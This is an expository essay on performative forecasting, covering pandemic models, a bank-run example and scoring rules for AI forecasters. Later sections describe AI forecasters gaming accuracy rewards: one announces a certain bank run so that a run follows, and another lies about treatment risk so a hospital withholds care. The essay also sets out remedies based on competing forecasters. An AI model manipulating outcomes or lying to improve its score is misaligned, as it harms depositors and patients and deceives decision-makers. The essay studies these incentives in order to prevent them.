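*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour.

The effect on advice appears in the records of SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group. At first, SAGE listed possible measures without recommending any. By 9 March, it was recommending that the epidemic be slowed but left open how. On 18 March, two days after discussing the Imperial paper, it called for schools to close immediately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that some members may have learned from the graph how large the shortage of beds would be.

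The paper also had a well-documented effect on policy. Within days of its release, the government introduced almost all the measures the Imperial team had recommended.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues call the effect on individuals more speculative. Their example is a German rule that allowed a household to meet only one other person at a time. Someone could obey it by seeing the same friend every week or a different friend every night. People who have seen an alarming projection may be more cautious and keep to the same friend. The model's results depend heavily on how well social distancing works, so publishing a projection can change one of the model's inputs.

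Studies from 2020 found that people in many places reduced their contacts before governments told them to. This shows that people respond to danger, but it doesn't show how much a projection adds to what they already know from case counts and the news. Researchers could measure that by publishing projections in some randomly chosen towns and only current case numbers in others.

Fewer people died than the Imperial paper projected for mild measures, but this did not refute the paper, because the government took stronger ones. A fairer test compares deaths with the projection for the measures the government took. Even this test can mislead if people became more careful than the measures required. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that doubts about the earlier projections may have contributed to the government's refusal to order the short lockdown that SAGE urged in autumn 2020.

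### Building in the reaction or judging the effects

In *Managing Performative Models* (2023), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two ways to deal with models that change what they describe. On the *mitigation* view, modellers should build people's reactions into the model, so that the published figure already allows for them. On the *appraisal* view, a model's influence can count in its favour, for example when a forecast leads people to behave in desirable ways.

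Suppose a city would have 10,000 infections next month if nobody changed their behaviour, and every 1,000 infections in the forecast make people cautious enough to prevent 600. A forecast of 10,000 would lead to only 4,000 infections. A modeller who follows the mitigation view would publish 6,250, the only forecast that would come true. But the city would then have 2,250 more infections than after the false forecast. Under the appraisal view, that difference could count in favour of the false forecast.

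The case for mitigation is that forecasters should tell people what will happen and leave them to decide what to do. Van Basshuysen and colleagues support attempts to model people's reactions but warn that those reactions are poorly understood and change over time, for instance when people tire of social distancing. A more basic objection is that accuracy gives no reason to choose one correct forecast over another, so a harmful outcome may come about by default, as it often did in the threshold game.

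The case for appraisal is that people make forecasts to use them. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare a modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably have a heart attack if he keeps smoking. If the patient quits and stays healthy, nobody thinks the doctor failed. The comparison supports honest warnings but does not justify the false forecast of 10,000 infections, because the doctor said what would happen if the patient kept smoking, and that may well have been true.

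The strongest objection to appraisal is about whose values are used to judge which effects are good. A modeller who wants to prevent infections may care less than the public about closed schools and lost jobs. Ortmann (2025) reports in *Performative Paternalism* that the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard consider it unjust and deceitful for scientists to steer people with models. They think these scientists present their own value judgments as science and prevent the public from making an informed choice.

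Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose a compromise in which people may consider a model's effects when they judge it afterwards, but modellers should ignore those effects when they build, select or use it. An inquiry could therefore praise a projection for having saved lives, but a modeller should not inflate a projection to save more lives. *Austinian model evaluation* is more permissive, arguing that changing the world can sometimes be a legitimate purpose of a model.

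The compromise does not help a forecaster who must choose among several correct forecasts before publication. Saying nothing is also a choice, since an economist who expects a bank run may cause it by saying so but leaves depositors without a warning by keeping quiet. Ortmann argues that steering people does not have to involve deceit or interfere with their autonomy, and thinks that some choice must be justifiable where forecasters cannot avoid such interference.

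### One bank and three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that makes the problem concrete. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

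| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | **10%** | 0.090 |
| 40% | 35.5% | 0.231 |
| 60% | **60%** | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | **90%** | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a bank run would be correct if the newspaper published it. If a run would cost depositors €1 million, their expected loss is €100,000 after the first forecast, €600,000 after the second and €900,000 after the third. The newspaper has at least four ways to deal with this choice.

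The newspaper could **publish what would happen without a forecast**. Suppose depositors who read nothing would act as if the chance of a run were 70 percent. The chance without a forecast is then 71.8 percent, but publishing that figure raises it to 73.8 percent. If depositors had started from 40 percent, the newspaper would publish 35.5 percent and the chance would fall to 30.4 percent. This method keeps the newspaper's preferences out of the figure, but it reinforces depositors' existing expectations. Nobody can check the figure once it is public, because depositors have then seen a forecast. A newspaper that covers many banks could keep some randomly chosen forecasts secret and judge its accuracy on those alone.

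**A forecaster can publish what would follow from each response.** If the bank has cash for 30 of its 100 depositors, the newspaper could write that it will survive up to 30 early withdrawals and fail if there are more. Under Boeken and colleagues' conditions for conditional forecasts, this works if the article affects the bank only through withdrawals. If other banks read it and stop lending to this one, the bank might fail after only 20 withdrawals. Even with a correct forecast, depositors would not know what the others will do, just as drivers would not with the table of travel times. A conditional forecast is more useful if an authority controls the condition. If a government guarantee would protect every deposit in full, the newspaper could write that a run is very unlikely with a guarantee. This would be true whatever depositors expected of one another, because a guarantee removes their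 reason to run.

The newspaper could publish all the correct forecasts, explaining that 10, 60 and 90 percent would each come true if published alone. But people may react differently to the list than to a single figure. If depositors acted on the average of the three figures, 53.3 percent, the chance of a run would be 51.7 percent, which is not on the list. The bank's chairman or a rival newspaper could then make one of the figures come true by endorsing it, so the newspaper would have left the choice to them.

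An accountable body, such as a public deposit insurer, should choose the forecast. It could choose 10 percent, which is as correct as 90 percent and lowers the expected loss by €800,000. But if the insurer cared only about preventing runs, it would do slightly better to publish the false figure of 0 percent. Its mandate should therefore allow only correct forecasts, and it should announce how it chooses among them before any bank is in trouble. If the bank's finances are so bad that only high forecasts are correct, the insurer would have to publish a high one or stay silent.

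The insurer also needs depositors to trust its forecasts. Suppose depositors would otherwise expect a 70 percent chance of a run and give the forecast only half the weight in their estimate. After a forecast of 10 percent, they would act on an estimate of 40 percent, and the actual chance would be 35.5 percent. If the insurer became known for always sounding calm, depositors would trust it less and its forecasts would do less to prevent runs.

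For this bank, a guarantee with a conditional forecast is the safest course if the government can afford it. Without a guarantee, the accountable body is the only one of the four options that makes someone answer for the choice. The case for such a body is stronger for forecasters with more influence. Van Basshuysen notes in *Performative Power in Science* that a prediction of a bank failure has little power if few people hear it and even fewer believe it. A central bank needs a public mandate, unlike an obscure blogger. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) assign responsibilities for predictive systems to developers, the organizations that use the systems, regulators and policy makers.

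### An AI with a reward for accuracy

If none of these people chooses, the AI's training may determine which forecast it gives. Developers often train forecasters with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true beliefs, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. In the bank-run table, the correct forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the forecast of 60 percent, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the correct forecasts are single probabilities like these, one that lies between two others never has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

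Like the lender with the inflated score, the AI can get a better score with an incorrect forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, a run follows 94.6 percent of the time and the expected error is 0.054, the lowest of any forecast it could make. An AI that is rewarded for accuracy and understands how readers react has reason to announce this even if it has no wish to harm the bank. The logarithmic rule, another common choice, gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast as certain does not happen. Under that rule, the AI would announce a probability of about 97 percent and produce a run 94 percent of the time.

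Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is common. If reactions are smooth and vary randomly enough, a forecast that leaves every outcome possible almost never has both the best score and the right probabilities. They also simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10. (With two outcomes, a forecast that is wrong by seven percentage points is about that far off.)

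For an event that either happens or doesn't, developers can design a scoring rule that makes the forecast's error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly people react. However, the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Even where such a rule works, the AI still scores best by giving either the highest or the lowest correct forecast, and which one depends on the rule, not on what is good for depositors.

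Repeated retraining would not reward the AI for changing outcomes, so it would give the AI no reason to cause a run. But the first forecast would still decide the result, as with the bulk order. The AI's forecasts would settle at 10 percent if the first one was below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it was above.

### Two forecasters in competition

An AI asked to forecast the outcome of each possible decision still has an incentive to manipulate the choice. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of patients who have a 90 percent risk of dying, or 20 percent if the hospital gives them extra care. Suppose an AI forecasts the risk under both options and the hospital chooses the option with the lower forecast. If the AI tells the truth, patients receive the care and its expected squared error is 0.16. If it falsely claims that the risk with extra care is 95 percent, the hospital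 withholds the care and the AI's expected error falls to 0.09, because deaths are easier to predict at a rate of 90 percent than at 20 percent. Nobody discovers the lie, since no patient receives the care.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so these differences always add up to zero. For each option, the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast anyone has made.

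Suppose both AIs claim that the risk with extra care is 95 percent. The hospital withholds the care and both score zero. If one AI switches to the truth, the hospital sees a forecast of 20 percent and provides the care. The honest AI then has an expected error of 0.16 and the other 0.72, so the honest one gains 0.56. Both lying is therefore not an equilibrium. Neither AI can gain by steering the hospital towards deaths that are easier to predict, because this would reduce both errors equally and leave the difference unchanged.

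Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, and that every forecaster tells the truth about that action. Forecasters may still be wrong about the options it rejects. The proof makes several assumptions:

- There is one decision-maker, who can rank all the possible results and keeps to the announced rule.
- There are at least two forecasters, and they all know the true probabilities.
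- Each forecaster maximizes its own score, given what the others report.

The assumption that both AIs are equally well informed matters. Suppose the second AI wrongly believes that the risk is 50 percent without extra care and 55 percent with it. The first AI beats the second by 0.12 if it tells the truth, but by 0.16 if it lies about the care, because the hospital then withholds it. Competition removes the reward for making the world more predictable, but a better-informed forecaster can still gain by steering decisions towards questions its rival knows less about.

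Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became better at predicting the results of actions the decision-maker took but worse at predicting the results of other actions, and the decision-maker's payoff stopped improving. Models trained to compete became more accurate about all actions, and the payoff kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. In the main tests, a model competed against itself or a slightly altered version of itself, so the rivals' knowledge was nearly equal.

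Boeken and colleagues study another remedy, which pays a single forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. The hospital could pay the AI for each patient who survives, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Survival is 80 percent with extra care and 10 percent without it, so the AI earns most by telling the truth as long as the largest possible bonus is less than 70 percent of the payment for a survival. Unlike Hudson's method, this requires the hospital to express its goals as a payment, which is even harder for a group whose members want different things.

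### From a hospital to a crowd of depositors

Hudson's proof does not extend to a group whose members each decide for themselves. An honest AI can save patients by telling the hospital that extra care works, because the hospital can then provide it. Two honest AIs could tell depositors that everyone will get their money if everyone waits, but no depositor can make the others wait, and one who expects a run still does best to withdraw.

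Part of the method does carry over. Suppose one AI publishes a forecast $p$ of a bank run, and a rival that knows how depositors will react then submits a secret forecast. The rival does best to submit the true probability, $f(p)$. Under squared error, the first AI's expected disadvantage is

$$\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2.$$

This is zero for each of the three correct forecasts and about 0.003 for a forecast of 100 percent, so the first AI no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain. But it has no reason to prefer a 10 percent chance of a run to a 90 percent chance, so someone still has to choose among the correct forecasts.

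If the deposit insurer chooses which forecast to publish, Hudson's theorem can apply, because the insurer is then the single decision-maker and the forecasts it could publish are its possible actions. Competing AIs would tell the insurer how likely a run would be after each forecast. Those probabilities would already include depositors' reactions to one another, so the proof would not have to treat depositors as decision-makers. The AIs' reports would have to stay private until the insurer had chosen, because depositors who saw them would react to them too.

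The assumption that the AIs know the true probabilities would be hard to meet. A hospital can learn from thousands of patients, but runs on any one bank are rare, and depositors' trust may have changed since the last one. The theorem also takes the insurer's preferences as given. If the insurer cared more about its own fund than about depositors, honest AIs would help it protect the fund.
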